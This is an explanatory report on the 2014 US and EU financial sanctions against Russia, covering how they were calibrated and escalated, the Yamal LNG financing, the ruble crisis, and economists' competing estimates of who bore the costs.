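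By the start of 2015, the foreign debt of Russian banks and companies had fallen to $547.6 billion, about $112 billion less than six months earlier. Part of the drop occurred because some of the debt was in rubles, and the ruble had lost much of its value against the dollar. BOFIT attributes most of the 2014 decline in bank debt to repayment but most of the decline in company debt to the weaker ruble, so the mechanism is clearest among the banks.

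### The settings officials could turn

Officials had at least five ways to tighten or loosen the restrictions:

- **Firms.** OFAC could add or remove a name without changing the rules for the others.
- **Maturity.** A shorter limit rules out more kinds of borrowing. The EU began at 90 days and moved to 30 in September 2014. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2014), as later amended, bans new securities of any maturity from April 2022.
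- **Debt or equity.** The American ban on new shares covered only the banks.
- **Old or new.** The EU, like the United States, left existing bonds and shares alone. A harsher version would have banned trade in those too.
- **Goods or services.** In July 2014 the United States and the EU restricted exports of equipment for Arctic, deepwater and shale oil projects. As Harrell points out, Western companies could still work on such projects with equipment that was already in Russia or came from elsewhere. The September bans on services closed that gap.

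Exempting existing securities protected Western investors as much as Russian firms. A ban on holding Sberbank's existing bonds would have forced every American fund that owned them to sell at once, probably at a steep loss. Singh noted that the actual rules let investors reduce their holdings at their own pace. Officials also largely spared derivatives and money markets, which he called the "dry tinder" of financial crises.

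The 2014 sanctions also did not cover the Russian government's bonds. Singh said he had worried at the time about the unpredictable effects of disrupting the market's benchmark asset during a period of stress. By 2018 he favored a ban on buying new government bonds, because Russia could better withstand the effects and investors had had years to get out.

### Terms that Europe could accept

A purely American ban would have left Russian companies free to borrow in London or Frankfurt. Any joint measures needed the agreement of the EU's members, which depended on Russian energy. The United States and the EU therefore left gas exports and existing oil production out of the energy restrictions. They targeted future oil production instead, reasoning that Russia would eventually need Arctic and shale fields to maintain its output.

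Washington also left Gazprom, Russia's largest energy company, free to borrow abroad, as Keerati notes in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*. The debt limits did apply to its oil subsidiary, Gazprom Neft.

The EU adopted its own version, *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*, on 31 July 2014, two weeks after separatists shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine. It resembles the American directives but differs on several points that mattered to banks and oil companies. The EU and the United States narrowed some of these differences in September.

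| | United States, end of July | EU, end of July | From 12 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank | No restrictions | New securities over 90 days banned | Both restrict it, with a 30-day limit |
| Long-term bank loans to listed banks | Banned | Allowed | Both ban them, but the EU exempts loans that finance permitted trade |
| Long-term debt of energy companies | Banned for Rosneft and Novatek | Allowed | Both restrict Rosneft, Transneft and Gazprom Neft; only the United States restricts Novatek |
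| Existing contracts for restricted oil projects | No ban on services yet | National authorities could approve exports under them | The United States gives companies two weeks to leave; the EU lets them continue |

For a few weeks around August 2014, US rules let Sberbank sell a five-year bond in New York, while EU rules barred it from selling one in Paris. A French bank could still lend it money for five years, because the EU's July rules covered securities and expressly left out loans. Harrell writes that this exemption was important to several continental European banks. The securities ban was still a real restriction, because Russian state-owned banks had placed €7.5 billion of the €15.8 billion of debt they issued in 2013 on European markets, according to AP's *EU Identifies 5 Russian Banks It Is Sanctioning*.

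The EU covered Sberbank earlier because it defined its targets by type, as major Russian financial institutions with majority state ownership and a mandate to promote the economy. Defining targets this way was partly a legal precaution. Since a 2008 ruling by the European Court of Justice, dozens of people and companies had successfully challenged EU asset freezes. Harrell explains that the EU increasingly preferred to sanction companies for characteristics such as state ownership, which it could prove more easily than misconduct.

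The September rules for energy companies followed the same approach. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 960/2014* (2014) applies to state-controlled companies with assets above 1 trillion rubles that earn at least half their revenue from crude oil or petroleum products. Gazprom and Novatek, which mainly sold gas, were not on the resulting list. The EU also exempted defense companies active in space or nuclear energy. It let listed banks' European subsidiaries receive emergency loans, which protected their customers in Europe.

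These concessions made the sanctions easier for Europe to accept, but they spread the losses unevenly. Because the EU respected existing contracts, the Italian company Eni could continue its deepwater partnership with Rosneft in the Black Sea, as Keerati points out, while ExxonMobil had to abandon its own.

### The gas plant that lost its dollars

Officials meant to spare gas, but the restrictions hit one of Russia's largest gas projects. Yamal LNG was a $27 billion plant on Russia's Arctic coast, designed to liquefy 16.5 million metric tons of natural gas a year for export by icebreaking tanker. Directive 4, the ban on oil technology, did not apply to it. But Novatek owned 60 percent of Yamal LNG, alongside France's Total and China's CNPC with 20 percent each, and that majority stake extended Novatek's 90-day debt limit to the plant. Loans that short could not finance the construction of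 an Arctic gas terminal.

The original financing plan soon failed. Patel (2014), in *Biggest Arctic gas project seeks route around U.S. sanctions*, reports that the U.S. Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign buyers pay for American goods, stopped studying whether to fund the project. Total dropped Yamal gas from its 2017 production target. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 4.472 billion loan for Yamal Liquefied Natural Gas* reports that the French bank Société Générale, which had been advising on the financing, left in 2014, as did two large law firms. *France's Total Wants $15 Billion From China to Fund Russian Gas Project* (2015), in The Moscow Times, quotes Total's chief executive, Patrick Pouyanné, on seeking Chinese money: "We would have preferred to do it with dollars."

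The owners then rebuilt the financing package without dollar loans from American lenders. *Russia's Yamal LNG circumvents sanctions with $12B in Chinese loans* (Soldatkin and Astakhova, 2016) gives the main amounts. A Russian state fund provided 150 billion rubles, then worth about $2.3 billion. Sberbank and Gazprombank, also under sanctions, lent €3.6 billion. Two Chinese state banks, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, lent €9.3 billion and 9.8 billion yuan, together worth about $12 billion, for 15 years. China's Silk Road Fund lent another €730 million, by AidData's count, and paid Novatek €1.087 billion for a 9.9 percent stake in the plant. The sale left Novatek with 50.1 percent, so the American debt limit still applied.

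The project still had some Western funding. Novatek's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) also lists a loan from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, insured by the Italian and French export credit agencies, and another from the Japan Bank for International Cooperation. The EU had never restricted Novatek's borrowing, so European banks could lend to the project in euros without breaking EU law. External financing totaled the equivalent of $19 billion, according to the annual report.

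The Chinese banks charged 3.3 percentage points above the benchmark rate during construction. The Russian banks charged up to 4.7 points, according to TASS's *Gazprom and Sberbank signed €3.6 bln loan agreement for Yamal LNG*. It is impossible to say how much of these margins was due to sanctions, because the dollar loans were never made and there are no terms to compare. The delay was small. The first tanker loaded in December 2017, and all three production units were running within another year.

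The calibration therefore failed twice at Yamal, because the sanctions disrupted a project they were supposed to spare and then did not stop it. Harrell calls the disruption unintended, though some officials considered it fortunate, and he faults the government's consultations with companies for not revealing the problem in advance. Singh testified to the Senate that "we did not target private companies", but Novatek was private, and OFAC had listed it in the first round.

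Yamal was also unusual because CNPC owned part of it and had agreed to buy 3 million tons of its gas a year for 20 years, which gave China its own reasons to finance it. Few other Russian borrowers could offer a lender as much. Keerati found that, apart from Yamal's yuan loans, Russian firms' foreign borrowing outside the main Western currencies remained negligible after 2014. The assumption that Russia could not easily replace Western capital mostly held.

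Officials could choose which loans to ban, but they had much less control over the ban's effects. Singh testified that the restrictions had "proved even more potent than we anticipated", but later in the same testimony he said their impact was in line with expectations. He acknowledged that markets and Putin's own decisions had set the speed of the downturn. The price of oil also plunged in the second half of 2014, and Harrell writes that the sanctions and the oil price together put more pressure on the Russian economy than officials had expected.

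## What the restrictions cost Russia and who paid

Economic pressure is loss, or the threat of it, that gives a government a reason to change its conduct. The loss can fall on firms on a sanctions list, such as a bank that has to pay more to borrow. The whole economy can also shrink, hurting people who have never dealt with those firms. And the loss can reach the people who decide policy, through their wealth, the state budget or their popularity.

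These harms do not always occur together. If a government rescues a listed bank with public money, the bank's accounts may look healthy even though the rescue strains the budget. A recession can make millions of households poorer without changing a president's mind.

### The ruble crisis of December 2014

Russia ran short of dollars in the second half of 2014 for two reasons. Crude oil, its main export, fell from about $110 a barrel in June to under $60 by late December, so exporters brought in fewer dollars. Companies that could no longer roll over their foreign debts also needed dollars to repay them. According to Keerati, the dollar rose from about 33 rubles at the end of 2013 to 54 a year later and 72 at the end of 2015.

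Singh told the Senate that the central bank spent about a quarter of its foreign currency reserves on a futile defense of the ruble before letting it fall. Imports became more expensive and inflation reached the mid-teens. During 2014 the central bank raised its main interest rate from 5.5 percent to 17 percent.

Most of that increase came in a single night, a few days after an unusual bond sale by Rosneft. In late December the company had to repay about $7 billion of the loans it had used to buy a rival, TNK-BP, in 2013. The sanctions kept it from refinancing them in the West. On 11 December it sold 625 billion rubles (then about $11 billion) of bonds in Russia without naming the buyers. The central bank agreed to accept the bonds as collateral, so a Russian bank could buy them and borrow rubles against them.

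Traders suspected that Rosneft would exchange the money for dollars. Rosneft denied it, but the ruble lost about a tenth of its value on 15 December. That night the central bank raised its interest rate from 10.5 to 17 percent. The ruble still fell briefly to about 80 to the dollar the next day.

Oil was also falling that week, so the bond sale was not the only cause. But the sale showed the limits of what the central bank could do for companies with foreign debts, since it could create as many rubles as Rosneft needed but no dollars. A company that borrowed rubles to repay a foreign loan first had to buy dollars with them, which pushed the ruble down for everyone else.

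Singh testified that banks needed government capital and lenient treatment from regulators to avoid insolvency, and that inflation-adjusted wages and spending collapsed. The economy shrank 2.8 percent in 2015, and the recession continued into 2016.

### How much of the recession came from sanctions

Economists have mostly blamed the oil price more than the sanctions. In 2015 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that sanctions could reduce Russian output by 1 to 1.5 percent by weakening investment and consumption. Ahn and Ludema (2017) explain in *The Sword and the Shield* that the IMF took this figure from a generic model of the economy and did not try to measure the effect directly.

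Singh gave the Senate two estimates of how much sanctions contributed to Russia's 2015 contraction, both in the same document. In the main text, he attributed between half and two-thirds of the contraction to oil and the rest to sanctions, which puts the sanctions' share at 0.9 to 1.4 of the 2.8 percentage points. In a footnote, he wrote that most credible estimates put that share at 10 to 40 percent, or 0.3 to 1.1 points. He called his main estimate conservative, although much of it lies above the range in the footnote, and he did not explain the method behind either.

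Keerati later built a simulated economy in which a few highly productive firms borrow abroad and the rest borrow at home. When simulated sanctions cut off about a third of the foreign borrowers, measured by their assets, output fell by 1 percent and household consumption by 2 percent. Keerati puts the actual falls in 2015 at 2 percent and 9 percent, and concludes that sanctions explain about half of the lost output and a fifth of the lost consumption. If output fell by 2.8 percent, as Singh testified, sanctions would explain a little over a third of the lost output.

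Even that estimate may be too high. Keerati set up the simulation so that Russian interest rates would rise as much as they did by 2015. But the central bank raised rates partly because cheap oil was weakening the ruble, so the simulated effect of sanctions includes some of the damage from oil. The result also depends heavily on banks in the model refusing credit to weaker firms. Without that feature, output fell by only 0.3 percent.

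Ahn and Ludema cite a 2015 study by Dreger and colleagues, who tracked the ruble's exchange rate alongside oil prices and an index of news about sanctions. They concluded that oil was the main reason the ruble fell, though unexpected news about sanctions may have made it more volatile.

It may be impossible to divide the damage exactly between the sanctions and the fall in oil prices. A country with good access to foreign loans can borrow to get through a fall in oil prices, and a country with high oil income can more easily repay its foreign loans. Russia lost both at once, so some of the damage came from the combination. All of these estimates are consistent with the sanctions costing about 1 percent of output, which is a substantial sum but a small part of the economic damage Russians suffered in those two years.

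The sanctions probably also slowed later growth by depriving Russia of investment and oil technology. Singh cited an IMF estimate that the economy could grow by no more than 1.5 percent a year over the medium term. He did not say how much faster it would have grown without sanctions.

Europe lost money too. Singh cited European Commission figures putting the losses at 0.3 percent of GDP in 2014 and 0.4 percent in 2015. The Commission called these losses "contained". The EU's economy was several times the size of Russia's, so the EU may well have lost more money from the sanctions than Russia did.

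### Three studies of company accounts

Figures for the whole economy cannot show which companies lost. Three studies used company accounts to find out, one by Ahn and Ludema, one by Keerati, and one by Nigmatulina (*Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, 2023). All three compare the change at sanctioned firms with the change at unsanctioned firms over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If a sanctioned firm's assets fall from 100 to 90 while a similar unsanctioned firm's fall from 100 to 70, the estimated effect of the sanctions is a gain of 20, even though both firms have shrunk.

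| | Ahn and Ludema | Nigmatulina | Keerati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 80,902 worldwide | About 600,000, all in Russia | 8,596 in Russia, each with at least $50 million in assets |
| Firms under sanctions | 545, plus 2,392 of their subsidiaries | Firms under US sanctions | 650, including subsidiaries |
| Comparison group | Unlisted firms in the same country and line of business | Unlisted firms in the same industry | Unlisted firms in Russia |
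| Period | 2012–2016 | 2012–2020 | Firms with accounts for 2013–2016 |
| Result for listed firms, relative to the others | Lost about a quarter of revenue, half of assets and a third of staff | Gained 38 percent more capital | Assets shrank by 29 percent less |

Ahn (2022) repeats these losses in slides also called *The Sword and the Shield*. Ahn and Ludema also found that sanctions raised a firm's chance of closing or going bankrupt by 3 percentage points, while only about 0.8 percent of other firms closed each year.

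Nigmatulina found almost the reverse. Firms gained staff, materials, capital, revenue and profits after the United States sanctioned them, and the gains in resources were larger at state-owned firms. In an earlier version of the paper, Nigmatulina (2022) estimated the relative gain in revenue at 21 percent.

Keerati's results show that the sanctions achieved their immediate purpose. New foreign borrowing by listed firms almost stopped, while other Russian firms borrowed less abroad but did not stop. Yet the listed firms held up better, perhaps partly because few of them had foreign loans to lose. Only 36 of the 650 had borrowed in Western markets, directly or through a parent company. Those that had shrank by about 9 percent more than the other listed firms, as the designers of the sanctions would have expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

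The listed firms have an advantage in every version of the estimate, but 29 percent is probably too high. The figure drops to between 20 and 23 percent when Keerati allows for differences in size, industry and political connections. It is about 16 percent in another test, which allows for the possibility that the listed firms were already growing about 5 percent a year faster before the sanctions.

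### Why the results conflict

Mixing the two sanctions lists seems to have little effect on the three headline results, which all combine firms under full blocking with firms under partial restrictions. Ahn and Ludema also report separate results for firms that faced only sectoral sanctions, American or European, and these are almost the same as the overall result. Compared with unlisted firms, these firms lost about 27 percent of their revenue, 48 percent of their assets and 37 percent of their staff.

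Keerati also separates the effect of losing access to finance from the additional effect of full blocking. Firms that lost only their access to finance did 28 to 33 percent better than unlisted firms, and full blocking made no clear difference. The two studies therefore disagree as much about firms on the SSI List as about the whole group, so the mixing of lists cannot be the main reason their results differ.

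The firms' location explains more, because only about three-quarters of the firms in Ahn's sample were in Russia, according to Ahn. Nigmatulina argues that he and Ludema confused the effect of sanctions on Russian firms with their effect on foreign firms owned by Russians, whose assets the West had frozen. In Ahn and Ludema's results, the firms connected to blocked individuals did lose the most, including about 55 percent of their assets. But her argument works less well for the sectoral sanctions, which froze no assets. Foreign subsidiaries of Russia's banks and energy companies may still have lost business because their partners were wary of them.

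The comparison groups also differ in size. The average unlisted firm in Ahn and Ludema's sample had about 48 employees, and many were much smaller than any firm Keerati studied. A firm that small may never have had a bank loan. If so, a credit shortage that hurt larger unlisted firms would not have hurt it, and listed firms would look worse by comparison.

Ajai Gaur, Alexander Settles and Juha Väätänen found that some businesses reorganized their subsidiaries to isolate the parts under sanctions, according to the University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked*. If a company group moves a factory from a listed subsidiary to an unlisted one, the accounts show a large loss at the first and a gain at the second, although the group still owns the factory. Ahn and Ludema also weight every firm equally, so a small subsidiary affects their average as much as Rosneft does.

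The studies may also disagree partly because they cover different periods. Gaur and his colleagues compared 180 sanctioned firms and hundreds of their subsidiaries with more than 36,000 other businesses between 2011 and 2020. The sanctioned firms lost a modest amount of revenue and staff at first, but two years later they were no worse off than the others. Ahn and Ludema's data end in 2016, so the early losses count for more in their results. But the difference in periods cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Keerati finds that listed firms were ahead over much the same period as Ahn and Ludema's.

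For companies inside Russia, Nigmatulina and Keerati make the more convincing comparison, because all the firms they study went through the same collapse of the ruble and rise in interest rates. The University of Florida study, which also finds no lasting disadvantage, gives them some support. Ahn and Ludema may still be right about the wider network of firms that Russians owned or ran abroad. These findings don't mean that sanctions were good for Rosneft or Sberbank, since their rivals may simply have done worse.

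### When the state pays

A listed firm can survive sanctions if someone else, such as its government, bears the cost. A government shields a firm when it uses its own money, contracts or credit to spare the firm that cost. In April 2014, the Russian government gave the fully blocked Bank Rossiya the sole right to handle payments for the $36 billion wholesale electricity market. That November, VTB, which was under partial restrictions, asked for $5.4 billion in state capital to offset its losses.

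Ahn and Ludema use a model to explain which firms a government will shield. In the model, sanctions raise a firm's costs by cutting it off from some foreign supplies. The government wants to buy some of the firm's products and offers it a contract. If the firm refuses, the government can nationalize it, but only at a cost.

If the government needs the firm's products badly enough to make nationalization a credible threat, the firm has little choice but to accept the government's terms. The government then takes all the profit but must also cover any losses to keep the firm running. If the government can do without the products, the firm keeps its profits and bears its losses, and sanctions may put it out of business.

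Suppose a shipyard sells $100 million of ships a year and spends $80 million building them. The navy needs the ships so badly that the government would seize the yard rather than lose them, so the government can demand the $20 million profit. Sanctions then force the yard to buy more expensive parts, which raises its costs to $110 million, and the government has to pay the yard $10 million a year to keep it open. The owners earn nothing either before or after the sanctions, so their accounts show no harm, but the government is $30 million a year worse off.

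(The example keeps the number of ships constant. In the full model, the yard would build fewer of them because each one costs more.)

To test this, Ahn and Ludema identified 374 strategic firms from official Russian lists of companies important to national security, the economy or the banking system. Forty of these firms were under sanctions. On average, the forty lost no revenue and were no more likely to close, as the model predicts. They still lost assets and staff, but only about half as much as other sanctioned firms. State ownership made no clear difference on its own. The results fit the model well, but they come from only forty firms and do not show money moving from the government to any of them.

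Nigmatulina has more direct evidence. She found that government contracts and total credit increased after sanctions at both private and state-owned firms, and that subsidies increased at state-owned firms. In her view, this help more than made up for the harm from the sanctions.

The government's response also made the economy less efficient. Her data show that the sanctioned firms already had more capital than they could use well, and the response sent them still more, even though it would have produced more elsewhere. She estimates that this lowered Russia's productivity by 0.33 percent between 2014 and 2020, and calls the decline self-inflicted.

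Estimates of the cost of shielding strategic firms vary widely. In 2017 Ahn and Ludema estimated that making up the firms' lost revenue cost $13 billion or more. By 2022 Ahn had raised that figure to $77 billion. He also counted $95 billion in losses at the sanctioned firms, for a total of about $173 billion, or 7.5 percent of Russia's 2013 GDP.

That total is not comparable to the 1 percent from the macroeconomic estimates. It is cumulative, and it is based on revenue, which includes the value of everything a firm buys from its suppliers. If a customer left a sanctioned firm for a Russian competitor, the firm lost revenue but the country did not. Ahn himself also calls the extrapolation behind the $95 billion naive.

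### When other borrowers pay

The cost could also fall on firms that the sanctions did not target. Before 2014, Russia's largest companies could borrow cheaply abroad, while most smaller firms depended on Russian banks. When the large companies lost their foreign lenders, they turned to the same banks. Their borrowing could leave less credit for smaller firms, an effect economists call crowding out.

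Suppose Russian banks have 100 billion rubles to lend, all of it to small firms, while an oil company borrows 20 billion abroad. Sanctions end the foreign loans, so the oil company turns to the Russian banks. Interest rates rise, which attracts another 5 billion in savings. The banks lend the oil company its 20 billion because it looks like the safest customer, and have 85 billion left for everyone else. All the borrowers now pay more interest, but the oil company borrows as much as before, while the small firms borrow 15 billion less.

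Keerati argues that small, unlisted firms did worse than listed ones because banks rationed credit, refusing loans to firms that were willing to pay the going rate. Without rationing, the listed firms should have shrunk more, because everyone who borrowed in Russia had to pay the higher interest rate and the listed firms also lost their cheaper foreign loans. In this account, unlisted firms do worse if rationing hurts them more than the loss of cheap foreign loans hurts listed firms. In the simulation, listed firms shrank by 7 percent right after the sanctions and unlisted firms by 27 percent.

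Those two figures cannot prove the explanation, because Keerati chose the simulation's settings partly to match the gap between listed and unlisted firms in the real data. The banks provide better evidence. Sberbank reported that in 2014, unlike in earlier years, much of the demand for new loans came from the largest companies. Gazprombank wrote that it was prioritizing sectors and companies "most resistant to economic recession and external impact". Keerati also finds that companies borrowing from sanctioned banks shrank by about 10 percent less than those borrowing from other banks. The sanctioned banks had attracted more deposits, so they had more to lend.

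Keerati and Nigmatulina disagree about why the banks did this. Keerati attributes it mostly to ordinary business caution, since large companies are safer customers in a crisis. The central bank raised its loans to banks from 4.8 trillion to 9.8 trillion rubles in 2014, but the money added about as much to the balance sheets of unlisted banks as to those of listed ones. Listed firms also kept most of their advantage when Keerati compared firms with similar ties to the state.

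Nigmatulina replies that the state dominates Russian banking, so the banks probably supported the sanctioned firms directly. She has a point, because Keerati could measure only how likely a firm was to get state help, not the help it got. The distinction may also matter little in practice, because a state-owned bank that lends to a state-owned oil company may be following both its own interests and the government's. Whatever the bank's motive, the loan leaves less credit for firms without such connections.

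### Whether only the targets paid

Ahn and Ludema call the sanctions "smart" in the sense that they hit their intended targets with relatively little collateral damage. Their method cannot show that the collateral damage was small, because comparing listed and unlisted firms in the same industry cancels out any harm that both groups suffer, such as higher interest rates. A large gap between the groups shows that the listed firms did worse, but the unlisted firms may also have been harmed.

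Ahn and Ludema did find some damage to firms outside the sanctions. Companies in which a sanctioned firm owned less than half were not legally restricted, but they lost nearly as much as the subsidiaries that were. Ahn and Ludema suggest that foreign partners could not easily tell which subsidiaries were restricted, so avoided them all.

*The Impact of Foreign Sanctions on Firm Performance in Russia* (Huynh, Hoang and Ongena, 2022) also found that the harm spread. It tested whether 788 publicly traded firms did worse in years when more foreign sanctions on Russia were in force, using data from 2000 to 2019. Energy companies were unaffected, even though they were among the main targets in 2014. Other companies earned lower returns, invested less and paid more for capital. The study does not separate sanctioned firms from unsanctioned ones, and other events in the same years could explain part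 of the result. Still, it gives little support to the idea that only the targets were harmed.

The sanctions named specific companies, but their effects spread well beyond them. A sanctioned company that lost a foreign loan could often get a Russian one instead, leaving another borrower without credit. The size of the targets made this more likely. In Keerati's simulation, the West could have cut off about 12 percent of the Russian firms that borrowed abroad, measured by assets, before other firms suffered more than the targets did. The actual sanctions covered 34 percent.

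Restrictions on technology might do less harm to firms that are not targeted. Keerati simulated a measure that made the targets less productive, for example by denying them important parts, and found almost no effect on other firms. But the simulation does not include the targets' suppliers and customers, who would be the first to suffer if a large factory slowed down.

It is much harder to tell how much the restrictions hurt the people in charge. Huynh and colleagues found no harm to firms connected to oligarchs close to Putin, but Ahn and Ludema found some of the largest losses at firms linked to blocked individuals. Any such personal losses would come mainly from asset freezes rather than the limits on debt.

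The state budget is a more likely channel. Ahn argues that shielding can count as a success for the sanctions, because it forces the target government to pay. He quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1967 about an attacker whose bullet does no damage but still imposes a cost, because the other side had to buy an expensive bulletproof vest. But Ahn warns that an authoritarian government can pass the cost on to the public. The Russian government could do this through lower spending, higher prices or scarcer credit, and then blame the West.

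Singh thought that even an authoritarian leader had to care about his popularity, and that enough economic pain would change Putin's decisions. He also found it plausible that Russian forces would have gone further into Ukraine in 2014 without the mounting costs. But he told the Senate that he didn't have the expertise to say whether the costs had mattered to Putin.

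## Raising the pressure in steps

Economic pain may change a leader's decisions, but a government that uses sanctions still has to decide how quickly to impose them. In 2014 the United States and the EU tightened sanctions on Russia slowly and threatened to go further at each stage.

This approach, called graduation, raises pressure in steps that depend on the target's conduct, while holding stronger steps back. Fortune's *Ukraine crisis* (2014) reports that American officials described the sanctions as a slowly tightening noose. They wanted to leave Russia room to back down, and they kept some economic measures in reserve in case it did not.

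Calibration means choosing the size of a single step, such as whether to ban loans of more than 90 days or more than 30, while graduation means deciding when to take the next step and what conduct will trigger it. A government can calibrate one measure carefully and never follow it up, or it can escalate on schedule with measures that are all poorly calibrated.

In a graduated response, the government has its next step ready, and the target's conduct decides when it comes. Delay is easy to mistake for graduation because in both cases the stronger sanctions have not arrived yet. The four months between Obama's order of 20 March and its first use were partly graduation and partly delay. Officials presented the wait as deterrence. But Edward Fishman, a former State Department official who wrote *Chokepoints* (2025), a history of American economic warfare, says in the ChinaTalk interview *American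 Power in the Age of Economic Warfare* that Western governments lacked the political will to act and did not know which sanctions their own economies could tolerate.

At a press conference on 27 April, excerpted in Kyiv Post's *Obama*, a reporter asked whether Putin was exploiting European anxiety to buy himself time. But Ukraine was responsible for part of the wait. An official in the White House's *Conference Call by Senior Administration Officials on Ukraine* (2014) said Kyiv had spent more than a month asking Washington to hold off while Ukraine tried to get a peace plan going.

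### From Geneva to Debaltseve

The table sets each Western step beside the Russian conduct before and after it. It relies mainly on Harrell and on White House briefings.

| What Russia did | What the West did or threatened | What Russia did next |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2014: agreed in Geneva to help calm eastern Ukraine, but by the American account did nothing to carry this out | 28 April: the United States blocked seven officials and 17 companies, and the EU listed 15 people. Washington warned that an invasion would bring sectoral sanctions | Kept supporting the separatists, without an open invasion |
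| Early May: backed armed groups that held towns in the east | 2 May: Obama and German Chancellor Angela Merkel threatened sectoral sanctions if Russia disrupted Ukraine's presidential election on 25 May | Mostly let the election go ahead, except in separatist areas |
| June to mid-July: sent more tanks, rocket launchers and other heavy weapons | 16 July: the United States imposed the first sectoral sanctions, and the EU took smaller steps | Kept sending weapons. On 17 July separatists shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 with a Russian missile, killing almost 300 people |
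| Late July: went on arming the separatists after the crash | 29 July: the United States added VTB, Bank of Moscow and Russian Agricultural Bank. 31 July: the EU adopted its own sectoral sanctions | August: sent more tanks and weapons, and late in the month its own troops |
| 5 September: supported a ceasefire signed in Minsk | 12 September: the United States and the EU tightened the sanctions anyway | 19 September: supported a further ceasefire agreement, though fighting continued |
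| January 2015: backed a new separatist offensive | Early February: Western leaders threatened wider sanctions | 12 February: agreed to a second ceasefire, Minsk II. Within a week, Russian and separatist forces took the town of Debaltseve. They did not try to take the port of Mariupol |

The 2 May warning was the clearest of the series because it specified an act, a date and a consequence. In the White House's *Remarks by President Obama and German Chancellor Merkel in Joint Press Conference*, Merkel called 25 May "crucial" and said that further sanctions would be unavoidable if the situation did not stabilize. Obama ruled out cutting off all Russian oil and gas exports, calling the idea unrealistic.

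Other triggers were vaguer, and one of them changed. In the White House's *Background Conference Call on Ukraine Sanctions* (2014), held on 28 April, officials said that a Russian invasion would bring sectoral sanctions. When a reporter asked what might come before that, an official replied that previewing the next step served nobody's interest. In July the administration in effect split this threat. It imposed limited sectoral sanctions in response to the flow of weapons, although it had not accused Russia of an open invasion, and an official explained that broad sectoral sanctions remained in reserve for "the most egregious potential escalation".

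The July step was limited. In *Russian Sanctions*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Kahn called it "not quite full" sectoral sanctions, partly because it left out Sberbank, though he thought it could still have systemic effects on Russia's financial system. The EU's response that day was even weaker. E&P's *Sanctions Against Russia Target Energy Sector* reports that European leaders agreed to blacklist companies and stop lending to public-sector projects in Russia.

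According to Singh, a government can escalate sanctions by broadening them to cover more targets or deepening them to hurt each target more. The American measures of 29 July mostly broadened them. They added three banks, which held 30 percent of the Russian banking sector's assets, according to an official in the White House's *Background Conference Call on Ukraine* (2014). The September measures did both, by adding Sberbank and shortening the maximum term of loans to the banks.

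After the July measures, the administration paused on purpose. An official said that it wanted their impact "to sink in" and to test whether Russia would de-escalate. He also listed four demands:

- recognize the elected government of President Petro Poroshenko;
- stop sending weapons across the border;
- end the military buildup beside it;
- press the separatists to negotiate.

The list did not mention Crimea. The administration refused to recognize the annexation and had separate sanctions for it, but tied the next steps to eastern Ukraine.

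The 12 September sanctions are the hardest step to reconcile with a graduated response, because they came a week after Russia supported a ceasefire. Western governments still had to respond to Russia's August offensive, and they may have wanted to hold Moscow to the deal. But if pressure rises after a concession, the target has less reason to make another. The Moscow Times' *EU Sanctions Rhetoric Pushes Down Russian Stocks* (2014) reports that Russian shares fell on the first trading day after the ceasefire as the EU sent mixed messages about new sanctions.

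### The case for steps

The argument for graduation has four premises, and the 2014 record supports some of them better than others.

The first reason for raising the pressure in steps is that a leader deciding whether to go further weighs the gain against the additional penalties he would face, not those already imposed. On 28 April an official said it made no sense "simply to cock every bullet in our gun". Once the West had used every sanction it had, Russia would have no further sanctions to fear if it advanced again.

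Suppose a further advance into Ukraine is worth 6 points to the Russian leadership, and the West can impose sanctions that do up to 10 points of harm. If the West imposes 2 points and holds back 8 in case of an advance, Russia would gain 6 points by advancing but lose 8, so it is better off stopping. If the West imposes all 10 at the start, it has no sanctions left to add, and Russia gains 6 points by advancing.

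This reasoning depends on sudden sanctions staying in place whatever Russia does. If the West could convincingly promise to lift them in return for restraint, Russia would lose 10 points of relief by advancing, and the sudden approach would deter better than the gradual one. Gradual sanctions therefore deter better only when the target believes threats of new sanctions more than promises to lift old ones.

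The second premise is that the target believes the threats. In the example, the 8 points held in reserve deter the advance only if the leader thinks the chance of facing them is above 75 percent. At even odds, the expected loss is 4 points, so the leader still gains by advancing.

Russia had reasons to doubt the threat made in March. It was still unfulfilled at the end of April, when a reporter told officials that shares of some large Russian banks had rallied because the latest sanctions list had spared them. Fortune's *Beware Russia, expect more sanctions from the West* (2014), published the day before the measures of 29 July, called it fair to criticize the earlier sanctions as incremental and timid. France was still insisting that it would deliver warships to Russia.

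The third premise is that a government learns from each step before it takes the next. Singh gave this as one reason to stage the sanctions. White House spokesman Josh Earnest made a similar point in July, when he said the new measures were "not the finish line" because the government still had to assess whether they were having the desired effect (*U.S. to Announce New Sanctions Against Russia*, The Moscow Times, 2014).

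Officials learned from the July rules and closed gaps in them in September. But the September measures came only six weeks after July's, so officials had much less chance to learn about the economic effects, which built up as old debts fell due.

They also had trouble reading the indicators they did have. On 16 July an official told reporters that Russia's central bank had spent nearly $51 billion defending the ruble since the start of the year. On 29 July an official put the year's spending at "over $30 billion", although a running total should not fall.

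The fourth premise is that allies may agree to a modest step when they would refuse a drastic one. All 28 EU members had to approve the EU's sanctions, and some got all their gas from Russia. Obama wanted to act together with the EU. When he finally went ahead alone on 16 July, the heads of American banks were furious, according to Fishman, because they expected business to move from New York to Frankfurt and London.

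The premise is sound, but the destruction of MH17 moved Europe more than any plan for escalation did. Most of the dead were Dutch. Fishman says that within days, Europeans who had been stalling were ready to match the American sanctions and in some respects exceed them. If the separatists had not hit the plane, the EU might have stayed a step behind the United States for months.

Kahn suggested another way to handle reluctant allies. He thought the United States could "go ahead of Europe and pull them along", because European banks feared American fines and many of their deals needed an American institution at some stage. He was writing before the crash, which came too soon to find out whether American action alone would have been enough.

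### Threats and the Russian stock market

Singh goes further than most defenders of graduation. He told the Senate that signals of future sanctions were at least as potent as the sanctions themselves, and that many of the worst days in Russian markets in 2014 followed signals rather than formal announcements. He did not give the dates or sizes of the falls.

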